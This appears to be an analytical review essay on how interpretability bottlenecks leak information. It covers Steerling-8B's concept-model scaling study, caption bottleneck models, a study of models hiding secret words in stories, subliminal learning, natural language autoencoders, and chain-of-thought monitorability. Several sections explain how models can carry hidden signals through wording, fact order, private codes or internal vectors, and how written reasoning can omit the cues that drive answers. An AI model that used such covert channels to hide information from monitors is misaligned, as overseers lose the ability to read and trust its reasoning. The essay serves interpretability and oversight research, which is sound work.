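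### The Guide Labs scaling study

Madsen and colleagues studied how scale affects language models as part of the work on Steerling-8B. They trained two kinds of model, an ordinary one that predicts the next token and a diffusion model like Steerling-8B, each with and without the concept module. They trained each of these four combinations at four computing budgets, with four to six model sizes per budget. Within a budget, larger models trained on fewer tokens. The models had from about 10 million to 5 billion parameters, not counting the concept module, and every module used the same list of 33,732 known concepts.

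The models with a concept module used between 10¹⁹ and 3.09 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, a 31-fold range, although the paper describes the study as covering three orders of magnitude of computing. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², about 250 times the top of that range, so predicting its properties from the smaller models is a long extrapolation.

Because the concept list is fixed, the concept module accounts for 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but about 4% in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this imbalance raises the smallest models' prediction errors and makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it is. The imbalance could have the same effect on measures of interpretability.

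They used four such measures. The first two are losses from the model's own training, computed on text that the model had not seen.

**Concept loss** measures how well the model detects the labelled concepts in a chunk of text. Lower is better.

L_concept = −(1/n) Σ_c [ y_c ln p_c + (1 − y_c) ln(1 − p_c) ]

Here n is the number of known concepts, y_c is 1 if the labels list concept c for the chunk and 0 otherwise, and p_c is the model's probability that the concept occurs at least once.

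**Concept independence loss** measures how much the known part k̂ and the unknown part û of the hidden state vary together, and lower values are better.

L_indep = (1 / (d²(M − 1))) Σ_a Σ_b [ Σ_t (û_ta − mean û_a)(k̂_tb − mean k̂_b) ]²

The inner sum runs over M tokens, and the outer sums pair each of the d coordinates of û with each of the d coordinates of k̂.

**Concept contribution** is the share of a token's score that comes from concepts and not from the residual ε. Higher is better.

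contribution = ( |k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| ) / ( |k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y| )

W_y is the row of the output matrix for token y. In the earlier "goal" example, the plausible split was 2.0 from known concepts, 2.1 from unknown concepts and 0.9 from the residual, so known and unknown concepts together contribute 4.1/5.0 = 0.82 of the total.

**Known concept alignment** measures whether a concept promotes words that fit its name. For each sampled concept c, the researchers find the tokens with the highest values of K_c·W_y, where K_c is the concept's vector. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how well those tokens match the concept's name and description. The measure is the average rating.

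### Trends and predictions

All four measures improved with computing, in both kinds of model. To describe the trends, Madsen and colleagues fitted two curves to each measure m:

m(C) = e ± A·C^(−β)

m(P, D) = e ± ( A_P·P^(−α) + A_D·D^(−β) )

C is the amount of compute, P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and e is the value that the measure approaches as these grow. The other constants are fitted to the data. Only the second curve accounts for how a compute budget is split between parameters and tokens.

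R² is the share of the variation between models that a curve explains. It ranged from 0.49 to 0.75 for the curves based on computing alone and from 0.62 to 0.94 for the curves based on size and tokens. The researchers then used the curves for the diffusion models to predict Steerling-8B's values:

| Measure | R², computing only | Prediction | R², size and tokens | Prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
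| concept loss | 0.65 | 0.002 | 0.89 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| independence loss | 0.75 | 2.157 | 0.94 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| concept contribution | 0.50 | 0.915 | 0.88 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| known concept alignment | 0.64 | 3.870 | 0.93 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

The predictions for concept loss, contribution and alignment were fairly close. For independence loss, the two curves lead to opposite conclusions. The paper emphasises the first curve's prediction, and describes Steerling-8B as better than expected because its loss of 1.550 is below the predicted 2.157. The second curve fits the small models much better, and Steerling-8B's loss was about two and a half times what that curve predicted.

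The first curve's 90% interval for e, the level that independence loss approaches with unlimited computing, is also wide, from 0 to about 3.7. The small models' results are therefore consistent with the overlap vanishing, but also with it levelling off well above Steerling-8B's value.

Concept loss and independence loss improved mainly with the number of parameters, while alignment improved mainly with the number of training tokens. Contribution depended on both. As a result, no single way of dividing a computing budget between parameters and tokens was best for all four measures.

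Alignment may already be close to its limit. In the teacher-forcing test described earlier, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached its rating of about 3.7 after at most 30 billion tokens. Steerling-8B, with more than five times as many parameters, reached 3.73 after 1.2 trillion tokens. Most of the improvement apparently comes early, and larger models and longer training add little.

The improvement in independence loss was clear only after a final phase of training, which Madsen and colleagues call annealing. In this phase, the learning rate falls to zero, the model stops receiving true values for the known concepts, and only the strongest concepts at each position remain active. Before annealing, independence loss in the diffusion models was between about 30 and 80 and had little relation to the amount of computing used, with an R² of 0.14. Afterwards, it was between about 5 and 20, and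 R² rose to about 0.8. Because annealing lowered the loss by a factor of 3 to 10, models can be meaningfully compared only if they finish training in the same way.

### Changes during Steerling-8B's training

Steerling-8B did not improve steadily during training. Independence loss stayed low for the first two thirds of pretraining, then rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7 and ended at 1.907. Contribution rose from 0.62 to 0.85 over the run, while alignment reached nearly 4 in the first third and then fell slightly.

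Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to two changes during training. The typical share of masked tokens gradually increased from 20% to 80%, so by the final third the model often had little text to work from. Teacher forcing declined over the same period, so the model relied more on its own concept estimates. The researchers think these changes are why the known and unknown parts ended up with overlapping information.

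This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a match in timing. The researchers did not do a full-scale run that changed one schedule while keeping the other fixed. They report that the effect was not visible in their small-scale tests, but those tests were poorly suited to detecting it. The tests used far less training, and the two interpretability measures tracked were contribution and alignment, not independence loss.

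The next stage, mid-training, returned to an even mix of masking levels. It also penalised overlap between the known part and the residual, as well as between the known and unknown parts. Independence loss fell by 19%, even though the model no longer received any true concept values. The model could therefore rely on its own estimates without increasing the overlap, at least with the new penalty and easier masking. Because several settings changed together, the result doesn't show which one helped.

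Instruction tuning, which trains the model to answer requests, reversed this improvement:

| After which stage | Independence loss | Contribution | Alignment | Concept loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pretraining | 1.907 | 0.851 | 3.73 | 0.002 |
| mid-training | 1.546 | 0.876 | 3.77 | 0.002 |
| instruction tuning | 2.863 | 0.893 | 3.81 | 0.002 |

The 85% rise took independence loss above both predictions from the small models. The comparison the paper presents as favourable uses the mid-trained model, which most closely matches the annealed small models. But people who chat with Steerling-8B use the instruction-tuned version, which has the most overlap of the three.

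Madsen and colleagues say the cause is unclear, because instruction tuning used the same interpretability losses as mid-training, apart from those for steering. They suggest that concepts may be harder to predict in conversations, because a user's question and the model's answer may not share concepts the way neighbouring chunks of an ordinary document tend to. They also suggest that answers are more direct than ordinary text and so express their concepts more clearly, which could explain why contribution and alignment improved at the same time.

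The size of the vectors could also affect the figures, because independence loss is based on covariance, which depends on scale. If every value in k̂ and û became ten times as large, the loss would become 10,000 times as large, although the amount of information the two parts share would not change. If both parts grew by only 17%, the loss would rise by about 85%, the same as the increase during instruction tuning. A rise or fall in the loss is therefore weak evidence of a change in shared information unless the scale of the vectors stayed the same.

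### What the four measures miss

None of the four measures tests whether a concept's score contains more information than its name conveys. In the earlier example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender, the model might score the concept 0.9 in sports passages about men and 0.8 in those about women, and later computation might use the difference.

The less confident score raises the concept loss for a passage by less than 0.00001, because the loss is an average over 33,732 concepts. Independence loss compares the known part with the unknown part, so it need not change if gender is absent from the unknown part. Contribution might even rise, because the output now depends more on the known concept. Alignment stays the same, because it depends on the concept's fixed vector and not on the score that multiplies it. The vector can promote "goal" and "referee" and get a rating of 5 whatever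 the score encodes. All four measures could therefore look good even if the score revealed gender every time.

Each measure also has a narrower weakness. For concept loss, it is that nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any one passage. The researchers' labelling model assigned about eight concepts to each chunk in a test sample. At that rate, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8/33,732, would have a concept loss of about 0.0022. Steerling-8B's loss is 0.002 to three decimal places at every stage, so that figure alone can't show how well the model detects concepts that are present.

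The labels are another limitation, because they come from a labelling model built on a 0.6-billion-parameter network, not from people. A separate language model rated the relevance of its labels on unseen text from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.94. A lower concept loss therefore means closer agreement with an imperfect labeller. A larger model may partly be learning to reproduce the labeller's mistakes, which can carry information that the concept's name does not convey.

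Independence loss is linear, so it would miss the earlier code, which depends on whether neurons match or differ. Madsen and colleagues chose a linear test because token scores are sums, so zero covariance keeps the contributions of the known and unknown parts from rising and falling together. This helps attribute a score to its parts, but it doesn't show that the unknown part lacks a concept. The penalty in pretraining also adjusts only the unknown part, so it doesn't remove extra information from the known scores.

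Contribution counts unknown concepts as concepts, although they have no agreed meaning during training. In the "goal" example, the result would still be 0.82 if the known concepts supplied 0.1 and the unknown ones 4.0. The instruction-tuned model's value of 0.893 could therefore mean that known concepts explain most of a prediction or almost none of it. In a test on a smaller model, removing the compression of the unknown concept vectors raised contribution from about 0.80 to 0.90 without changing known concept alignment. Contribution can therefore rise entirely because the unknown concepts have more capacity.

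The improvements with scale are also less surprising than the paper suggests. Training minimizes concept loss and independence loss, and it encourages higher contribution through the reconstruction loss and the random dropping of the residual. Larger models usually reach lower training losses, so these three measures would probably improve even if leakage did not fall. Alignment is a more independent check because no loss directly rewarded it during pretraining, although the concept-injection phases of mid-training, described earlier, could have raised it.

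The results partly support the second prediction. As the models grew, they matched the concept labels more closely and relied less on the residual. But information can also bypass the named concepts through the unknown concepts, and contribution doesn't show whether the models relied less on those. The first prediction is about extra information inside the known scores. The study didn't measure that information, so the trends can't rule out the prediction.

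Madsen and colleagues also have a commercial interest in the outcome. They work at Guide Labs, which developed Steerling-8B and offers it through its product Clarity. The company raised $9 million in seed funding, according to *Guide Labs*, a trade-press article in Pulse 2.0. The researchers also published unfavourable results, including the rise in independence loss, and the company has released the base and instruction-tuned models. Outsiders can therefore test the finished models for leakage, but the evidence for the trend across sizes currently comes from one company's experiments, using measures it chose itself.

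### The missing direct test

No published study appears to have directly measured leakage in the concept layers of language models of several sizes. Such a study would train the same design at different sizes and calculate a measure such as CTL, ICL or I(y; ĉ | c), the information that the predicted concept scores add about the label once the true concepts are known. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* tests classifiers based on RoBERTa and GPT-2, but compares them on accuracy, efficiency and human ratings.

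Existing measures would need some adaptation for a model like Steerling-8B. The accuracy-based measure from Kalampalikis and colleagues is unsuitable because it exempts models with side channels. The LEAK score from Debole and colleagues is easier to adapt, since researchers could calculate it from the known concept scores alone on a text classification task. They would need careful human labels, because errors in automatic labels could be counted as leakage.

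Studies of other kinds of leakage don't answer this question, and their results differ. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) examined how irrelevant words in a prompt affect a model's output. In Llama base models, one measure of this effect fell with size, from 0.83 to 0.69 on one set of prompts. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) found that larger Llama models leaked more information into written stories.

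## Can a bottleneck made of ordinary text leak through its wording?

A text bottleneck can leak information through its wording, even though a person can read everything that the next stage receives. Words are discrete, so a description can't hide a label in decimal places as a graded score can. But rounding protects a concept layer by leaving only two possible values for each concept, and ordinary language allows far more variation. A writer with a fixed message still chooses a topic, which details to include, their order and which synonyms to use. If those choices depend on something that the message doesn't state, the text carries more than its plain meaning.

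### Ten word choices in one caption

An invented photo caption reads, "A small bird with a grey back and a pale breast sits on a thin branch near some big leaves. The photo seems slightly blurred." Without changing the plain meaning, the writer could replace "small" with "little", "grey" with "gray", "pale" with "light", "sits" with "perches", "thin" with "slender", "near" with "beside", "big" with "large", "photo" with "picture", "seems" with "looks" and "slightly" with "somewhat".

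Ten two-way choices of wording allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the caption. If all the versions are equally likely, the choice among them carries log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits beyond the caption's plain meaning. Identifying one of 200 bird species takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, so eight of the ten choices could encode the species. A person who checked the caption against the photograph would find every version equally accurate.

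A text can also leak information through the order of its facts and its choice of details. Five facts can appear in 120 orders, which can carry up to 6.9 bits. There are 15,504 ways to choose five of twenty true details, which can carry up to 13.9 bits.

These are upper limits, and reaching them would take a perfect code, but even a weak habit in wording can leak some information. Suppose a captioning model writes "perches" instead of "sits" for 60% of finches and 40% of sparrows, and the two kinds of bird are equally common. Such habits add up, like the weak concept scores described earlier. A classifier that counts ten independent habits of this strength would be right about 73% of the time.

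### What Caption Bottleneck Models rule out

Caption Bottleneck Models, designed by Cagliyan and colleagues, classify an image using only machine-written captions. For most of the test sets, a small vision-language model from the Qwen family writes five captions per image. It is instructed to describe visible attributes such as colour, shape and texture, and discouraged from naming the object. A filter then replaces any remaining class or group names with a neutral phrase such as "the object". RoBERTa, a separate language model, learns to predict the class from each caption, and the system averages its scores over the five captions.

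The researchers describe this design as leakage-free by construction. It does rule out several routes for leakage. The classifier receives no pixels or image features, so no image information can bypass the text, and it receives no graded scores from the captioner. The captioner's parameters never change, so it can't learn a code from the classification task. The filter also prevents the classifier from reading off a listed class name.

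The classifier can still use the captioner's habits, because it learns from the captions that the captioner wrote, including any mistakes and recurring phrases. This makes the design closer to sequential training than to the independent training of hard concept models, to which Cagliyan and colleagues compare it.

The captioner may also recognise the object before describing it. If it recognises a goldfinch, it might mention black wings even if the photograph doesn't show them. The filter would delete the word "goldfinch", but the choice of details could still reveal the species. Someone reading the caption would think the classifier had relied on visible wings, when it had relied on the captioner's unstated identification of the bird.

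One experiment shows that the content of the captions matters. For the bird species that the classifier most often got wrong, the researchers inserted a phrase associated with the correct species into each caption, and accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.5%. They had ranked these phrases by how much deleting them lowered the score of the correct class, so they were likely to help. The result doesn't show whether the classifier also uses the wording around the phrases. Rewriting every caption with synonyms and measuring accuracy again would test that, but the paper reports no such experiment.

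Freezing the captioner is the most important protection. If designers instead trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the classifier was right, then among the 1,024 equally accurate bird captions, those whose wording happened to help the classifier would earn more reward and become more common. The classifier would also learn to rely on that wording. Penalising false statements wouldn't prevent this, because every version is true. The choice of synonyms would carry leaked information, as decimal places do in a jointly trained concept layer.

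### Captions lose detail but can still leak

Captions leave out much of what an image contains, a loss that Cagliyan and colleagues acknowledge. Their caption system correctly identified 84.2% of flowers and 76.9% of birds, while HybridCBM, a concept bottleneck that works from image features, reached 99.2% and 84.3%. On photographs of food, the caption system was slightly better, at 93.7% against 92.6%. The two systems use different underlying models, so the gaps don't reflect only what the captions left out.

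Kodathala and Vunnam (2025), in *The Describe-Then-Generate Bottleneck*, tried to measure directly how much is lost when a picture is put into words. One Gemini model drew a picture from each of 150 prompts, another described the picture, and the first redrew it from the description. Of the pairs of original and redrawn pictures, 99.3% exceeded the researchers' threshold for substantial degradation on a standard measure of perceptual difference, and 91.5% fell short on a measure of structural similarity. Colours survived better, with about 20% of pairs past the threshold.

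This is weak evidence about descriptions, because image generators produce different pictures from the same prompt. The researchers didn't compare two pictures generated from each original prompt, so their figures combine the loss in the description with ordinary variation in the generator. They also used only one family of models and one short instruction, "Describe the Image".

A caption can omit nearly everything in a photograph and still leak the species label, because the photograph takes many thousands of bits to store and the label takes fewer than eight.

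### Stories written with a secret in the prompt

*Can You Keep a Secret?* shows how much wording can reveal when nobody has trained the writer and reader to cooperate. The researchers gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and asked for a short story of five to eight paragraphs. The 15 secrets included objects such as "violin", abstract ideas such as "patience" and neutral words such as "invoice". A guesser, by default the same model as the writer, then read two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one that belonged to a given word. Random guessing would be right half the time.

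No story contained its secret word. The table shows how often the guesser chose correctly under this instruction and under a stronger one to avoid every theme or image associated with the word. In a harder test, the guesser had up to 20 attempts to name the word from a single story.

| Model | Told not to reveal | Told to avoid all associations | Exact word named, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 |
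| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 |

Much of the leakage came from the choice of subject. When the secret word was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. A reader could easily notice the lighthouse but would have no reason to suspect that it came from a word in the model's instructions.

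The stronger instruction mostly reversed the effect. When told to avoid "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and speeds away in his car. The guessers then tended to pick the wrong story, so a reader who knew about the reversal could choose the other one. For GPT-5.4, that reader would have been right 91% of the time. But naming the word became much harder, with exact guesses across all seven models falling from 45 in 210 trials to 2.

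Leakage also depended on how much freedom the task allowed. For short jokes, the five models in the main analysis scored between 46% and 55%. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets, so that joke could not reveal which of the 11 it had. For five-paragraph essays on a topic the model chose, only Llama 4 was clearly above chance, at 71%. A text bottleneck with a strict format may therefore leak less than one that allows free prose.

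The researchers also gave the stories to other models, to check whether the signal was in the text or only in a model's familiarity with its own style. Opus matched DeepSeek's stories to their secrets 87% of the time, better than DeepSeek's own 78%. DeepSeek was right about Sonnet's stories only 57% of the time, compared with 71% for Sonnet itself. The measured leakage therefore depends partly on the reader's skill.

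Two models stayed close to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 45%, and 48.5% when the choice was between a story with a secret and one without. GPT-5.4 scored 42%, which the researchers interpret as a slight tendency to steer its stories away from the secret. The published significance tests support this interpretation but overstate the certainty. The 420 trials per model come from the 105 possible pairs of 15 words, so the same stories apparently recur in many trials. GPT-5.4's below-chance scores with two other word lists, 41% and 33%, are better evidence. Opus and DeepSeek, as outside guessers, couldn't identify its secrets either, scoring 43% and 50%.

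### Does size or training explain the pattern?

In the same study, Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while one with 70 billion scored 84%. In the Gemma 3 family, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 59%, and the 12-billion and 27-billion models scored 83% to 84%. The researchers suggest that larger models attend better to their instructions and write more varied stories, which gives the secret more opportunities to influence a choice.

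The Llama comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the three models come from different versions (3.2, 3.1 and 3.3). The Gemma models belong to a single release. In both families, however, each model apparently guessed the secrets in its own stories, so a small model might score 50% either because its stories reveal nothing or because it can't interpret the clues. Having one strong model read the stories from every size would separate these explanations.

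Size can't easily explain the results for the largest models. Guessers matched GPT-5.4's stories to their words 99% of the time when the model wasn't told to keep the word secret, and 42% of the time when it was. For Opus, they succeeded 78% of the time in both cases. That the same instruction affected the two models so differently suggests differences in training. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their models' sizes, so outsiders can't check whether the results vary with size.

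A model's size may affect whether a word in the prompt influences its story at all, and its training may affect what it does when told to suppress that influence. The evidence for the effect of training is stronger because it comes from changing only the instruction.

### A preference that passes through numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one language model can pass a trait to another through text in which a reader would find no trace of it, an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained more than numbers and separators, then trained a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named cats more often than it had before this training.

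Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed between models only when they shared a base model. One proposed explanation is that a model's parameters serve many purposes, so making one token more likely also raises the probability of certain unrelated tokens. Training a model to prefer cats, for example, might make particular digits slightly more likely in its output. Training a second model on those digits could then strengthen its preference for cats, but only if it has the same accidental connections between tokens.

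Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is also fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model by leaving its original weights unchanged and training a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how many independent directions it can use. In the paper's experiments on open models, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when all of the weights were trained.

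The effect also depended on the prompt. Before training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the prompt began with the same instructions as in training, but in only about 13% without those instructions. With different instructions, again used in both training and testing, the figure rose to 97.9%. Cloud and colleagues saw the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the LoRA-based explanation remains untested on those models.

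Subliminal learning requires a student that trains on the teacher's text, so just reading a caption would not cause it. It is also unlikely to affect Caption Bottleneck Models, where the captioner and the classifier come from different model families, though the classifier can still learn ordinary statistical patterns in the captions. Subliminal learning is a greater concern when the writer and the reader start as copies of the same model and then train on text that passes between them.

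### Internal states translated into text

Natural language autoencoders have that arrangement. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed them at Anthropic to describe what a language model represents internally. A writer, which starts as a copy of the model under study, receives one hidden state h and produces an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. A reader, made from the model's earlier layers, receives only the explanation and tries to reconstruct h. The researchers train the two together to reduce the squared distance between h and the reconstruction ĥ, and report

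fraction of variance explained = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where E denotes an average over many hidden states and h̄ is the average hidden state. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means doing no better than always answering h̄. The finished systems for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective does not require the explanation to be true or even readable. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on another Claude model's summaries of text, and added a penalty to keep the writer close to its initial style. In some early runs without the summaries, the explanations became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. Joint training can therefore produce text that is meaningless to a person but still carries information for the reader.

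The researchers tested the finished systems for a subtler code by transforming the explanations before passing them to the reader. Paraphrasing, shuffling the bullet points and translating into French each lowered the score only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. If the writer had been encoding much information in its synonyms or in the order of its points, as in the bird caption, these changes should have destroyed it. Shortening the explanations to two or three sentences, or rewriting them to be coherent, lowered the score much more, but those changes also remove content, so the larger drop isn't evidence of a code.

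Paraphrasing a text keeps its claims, so a paraphrase test can't detect information carried by the choice of claims. Even false claims can carry information. One explanation of a passage on Korean history referred to a historical source that the passage never mentioned. A person who checked this claim would reject it, but the model reading the explanation can still use it as evidence that the passage is about Korea. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting false claims related to the passage hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims, and deleting true claims hurt it most, though the differences were noisy.

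*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tests this weakness more severely. It describes two autoencoders trained on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The first started from Claude's honest descriptions of text, and the second from Claude's deliberately false ones. After the initial training, the first scored 0.61 and the second 0.33. By the end of the joint training, they scored 0.70 and 0.68, although a judge model rated only 0.7% of the second autoencoder's claims as plausible.

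The two systems may have scored alike because both usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each description, which covers that last word, scored 0.67. The authors also suggest that the false claims vary with the passage in a way the reader can learn, perhaps through something like subliminal learning. Paraphrasing the false descriptions would help show whether the information is in their wording or their content. The honest version was not very accurate either. The share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during joint training, while reconstruction improved.

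Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that results like these arise because reconstruction rewards a text for identifying a hidden state, not for correctly describing what that state does. In their example, an explanation mentions words such as "sorry" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the words alone are enough to locate the hidden state, replacing the claim about softening bad news with a false one might hardly change the reconstruction score. The deletion experiments don't show whether this happens, because they tested only claims about the input text, not claims about the model's reasoning.

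The explanations can still contain real information. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to infer a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. For almost every phrasing of the question, the model was more accurate when it read explanations of a few of its own hidden states than when it read the original text.

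However, better reconstruction did not always make the explanations more useful. On two tests, one on the book's period and the other on the technique behind a mathematical answer, performance rose early in training and then declined while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may drop information that matters to an auditor if other information helps reconstruction more. When they added a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones in a short final phase of training, the claims became substantially more accurate. Using both throughout training made the explanations vague.

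Another check would be to train a new reader, from an unrelated model family, on the same explanations. If it reconstructed the hidden states much worse, the original pair might be relying on a private convention. A close relative of the original model would be a poor substitute for the unrelated one. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that existing autoencoders work on lightly fine-tuned versions of a model with little loss, so the original and fine-tuned models evidently represent information in much the same way.

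### Short lists of concepts in place of prose

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) compress a model's internal states into a short list of concepts instead of a passage of text. At each token, an encoder scores the hidden state on each of 32,768 learned concepts and keeps the 16 highest. A decoder, built from a copy of the same model, receives only those concepts and learns to predict the text that follows. Further training teaches the decoder to answer questions such as whether the model is using a shortcut.

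An auditor reads a description of each concept, but the decoder receives graded scores multiplied by learned vectors, not the descriptions. A separate automated process writes the descriptions afterwards. The design is therefore a concept layer with soft values, and it can leak like any other such layer. As in Steerling-8B, the choice of active concepts can also carry information, up to log₂ C(32,768, 16) ≈ 196 bits per token in this design.

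The descriptions sometimes match the decoder's use of the concepts only loosely. In one test, the prompt indirectly described the user as male, and the decoder had to identify which gender the model was assuming. The relevant active concepts had descriptions about the names "Jeff" and "Luis", neither of which appeared in the prompt. These concepts evidently helped convey that the user was male, but a person reading the list might think the model had confused the user with someone else.

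A paraphrase test would not work here, because changing the descriptions would not change the decoder's input. A comparable test would be to give a language model the written descriptions, without the scores or vectors, and ask it the same questions. If it answered much less accurately than the decoder, the missing information would have to be in the parts of the layer that the auditor can't read.

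## Is a model's written reasoning a text bottleneck?

Most frontier language models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. This reasoning usually isn't a text bottleneck, because the model can still read the original question when it answers.

Suppose a user pastes in a restaurant review, asks whether it is favourable, and adds, "My boss thinks it is." The model writes, "The reviewer praises the lamb and the waiter, so the review is favourable," and answers yes. If we delete the remark about the boss and keep the reasoning word for word, the answer could not change in a text bottleneck, because the answering stage would receive the same text. It could change in an ordinary model, which also receives the question when it answers, so the question acts as a side channel around the reasoning. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth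 and colleagues, 2024) cites two findings from 2023 that are consistent with this. Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's reasoning often doesn't mention misleading cues in the prompt, and Lanham and colleagues found that changing the reasoning may not change the answer.

Information can also bypass the written reasoning through the network's internal vectors. Each layer takes as input the vectors that the previous layer computed at earlier positions, not just the words at those positions. The model computes the vectors for its reasoning with the question in its context, so they can hold details of the question that the words leave out. Hiding the question from the answering stage would therefore not make the text a bottleneck if that stage could still use those vectors. A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold up to 65,536 bits, while one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries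 at most 17.

### Answering from the reasoning alone

To turn written reasoning into a text bottleneck, designers need a second stage that starts afresh from the words and sees nothing else. Viteri and colleagues built such a system by training Llama 3.1 8B to play both parts. It first reads a question and writes a short piece of reasoning. It then predicts the answer from that reasoning, with the question removed. The reward is

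R = ln π(answer | reasoning) − ln π′(answer | reasoning′)

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the correct answer, and π′ is the probability that a frozen copy gives after reading its own reasoning. The reward is high when the new reasoning makes the correct answer easier to predict than the old reasoning did. A penalty keeps the model's writing close to that of the frozen copy.

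For comparison, the researchers trained a second model in the same way but let it see the question when it answered.

| Task | Limit on reasoning | Accuracy, reasoning only | Accuracy, question and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| adding fifteen numbers | 150 tokens | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 50 tokens | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| school maths problems (GSM8K) | 100 tokens | 57.1% | 63.3% |
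| exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 150 tokens | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| short word problems (SVAMP) | 50 tokens | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| average | | 66.6% | 70.2% |

Performance fell by less than four points on average, but by 13 points on the exam questions. Much of the gap on the school maths problems comes from the training method. A simpler version, which did not adjust the model directly through the reward formula, reached 62.2%.

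These results come from a small model that wrote at most 150 tokens. A text bottleneck could hinder a frontier model much more when it works on a large body of code, because the model would have to copy every relevant line into its reasoning or do without it. The results also don't cover tasks that depend on the exact wording of a long document.

Training also made the reasoning more useful to a reader. On the addition task, Llama at first listed all the numbers and then gave a wrong total, but after training it wrote a running total at each step, which anyone can check. When the researchers deleted or garbled parts of the reasoning on the science questions, the restricted model's accuracy fell by 25 points more than that of the model with the question in view. On the addition task, the two models' accuracy fell by almost the same amount, because both depended heavily on their running totals.

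The writer and the reader share all their parameters and train together, the arrangement most likely to produce a private code in the wording. To test for such a code, the researchers gave Llama's reasoning to three models from other families: Mistral, Phi and the much older and smaller GPT-2. As training went on, the correct answers became easier for those models to predict too. Much of the useful content was therefore in a form that unrelated models could use. The test would still miss a code that gave Llama some additional help, because it did not require the other models to improve as much as Llama did.

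Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect bottleneck of this kind guarantees only that the reasoning is sufficient for the answer. The model could still work out the answer while reading the question and then write a plausible justification for it. A concept layer has the same limit.

### When the model has to write something down

An ordinary model has access to its question at all times, but it can do only a limited amount of computation between one token and the next. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for reading written reasoning on this limit. Within a transformer, information moves from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones. A result from a high layer can get back to a low layer only if the model writes a token, which then enters the lowest layer as new input.

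If a model has eight layers, and each can do one step of a calculation in which every step needs the previous result, the model can do eight steps before it has to write something. A 40-step calculation then takes five such stretches, with at least four tokens between them. The number of stretches depends on the length of the chain, not the total amount of work. Adding sixteen numbers takes fifteen additions but only four steps, because the model can add pairs at the same time.

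Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, made this idea measurable. They break a network's computation into simple operations on at most two numbers and define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of operations between readable points, such as tokens. The minimum possible depth is hard to find exactly, so they calculate upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bound rises from 4,490 at 1 billion parameters to 11,662 at 27 billion, a 2.6-fold increase for about 27 times as many parameters.

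The reason is clear from an approximate formula in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026):

depth ≈ L · (4·log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the length of the hidden state and S is the number of tokens in the text. With 100 layers, hidden states of 8,192 numbers and about a million tokens, the depth is 100 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 8,900. Doubling the length of the hidden state raises the depth to only 9,300, while doubling the number of layers doubles it. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with written reasoning that had a depth above 17,000.

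Some newer designs would remove this limit. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its hidden state back in as input instead of a token. A thousand of these steps would multiply the depth by a thousand, to 8.9 million in this example. A looped transformer runs the hidden state through the same layers several times before each token, which multiplies the depth by the number of loops.

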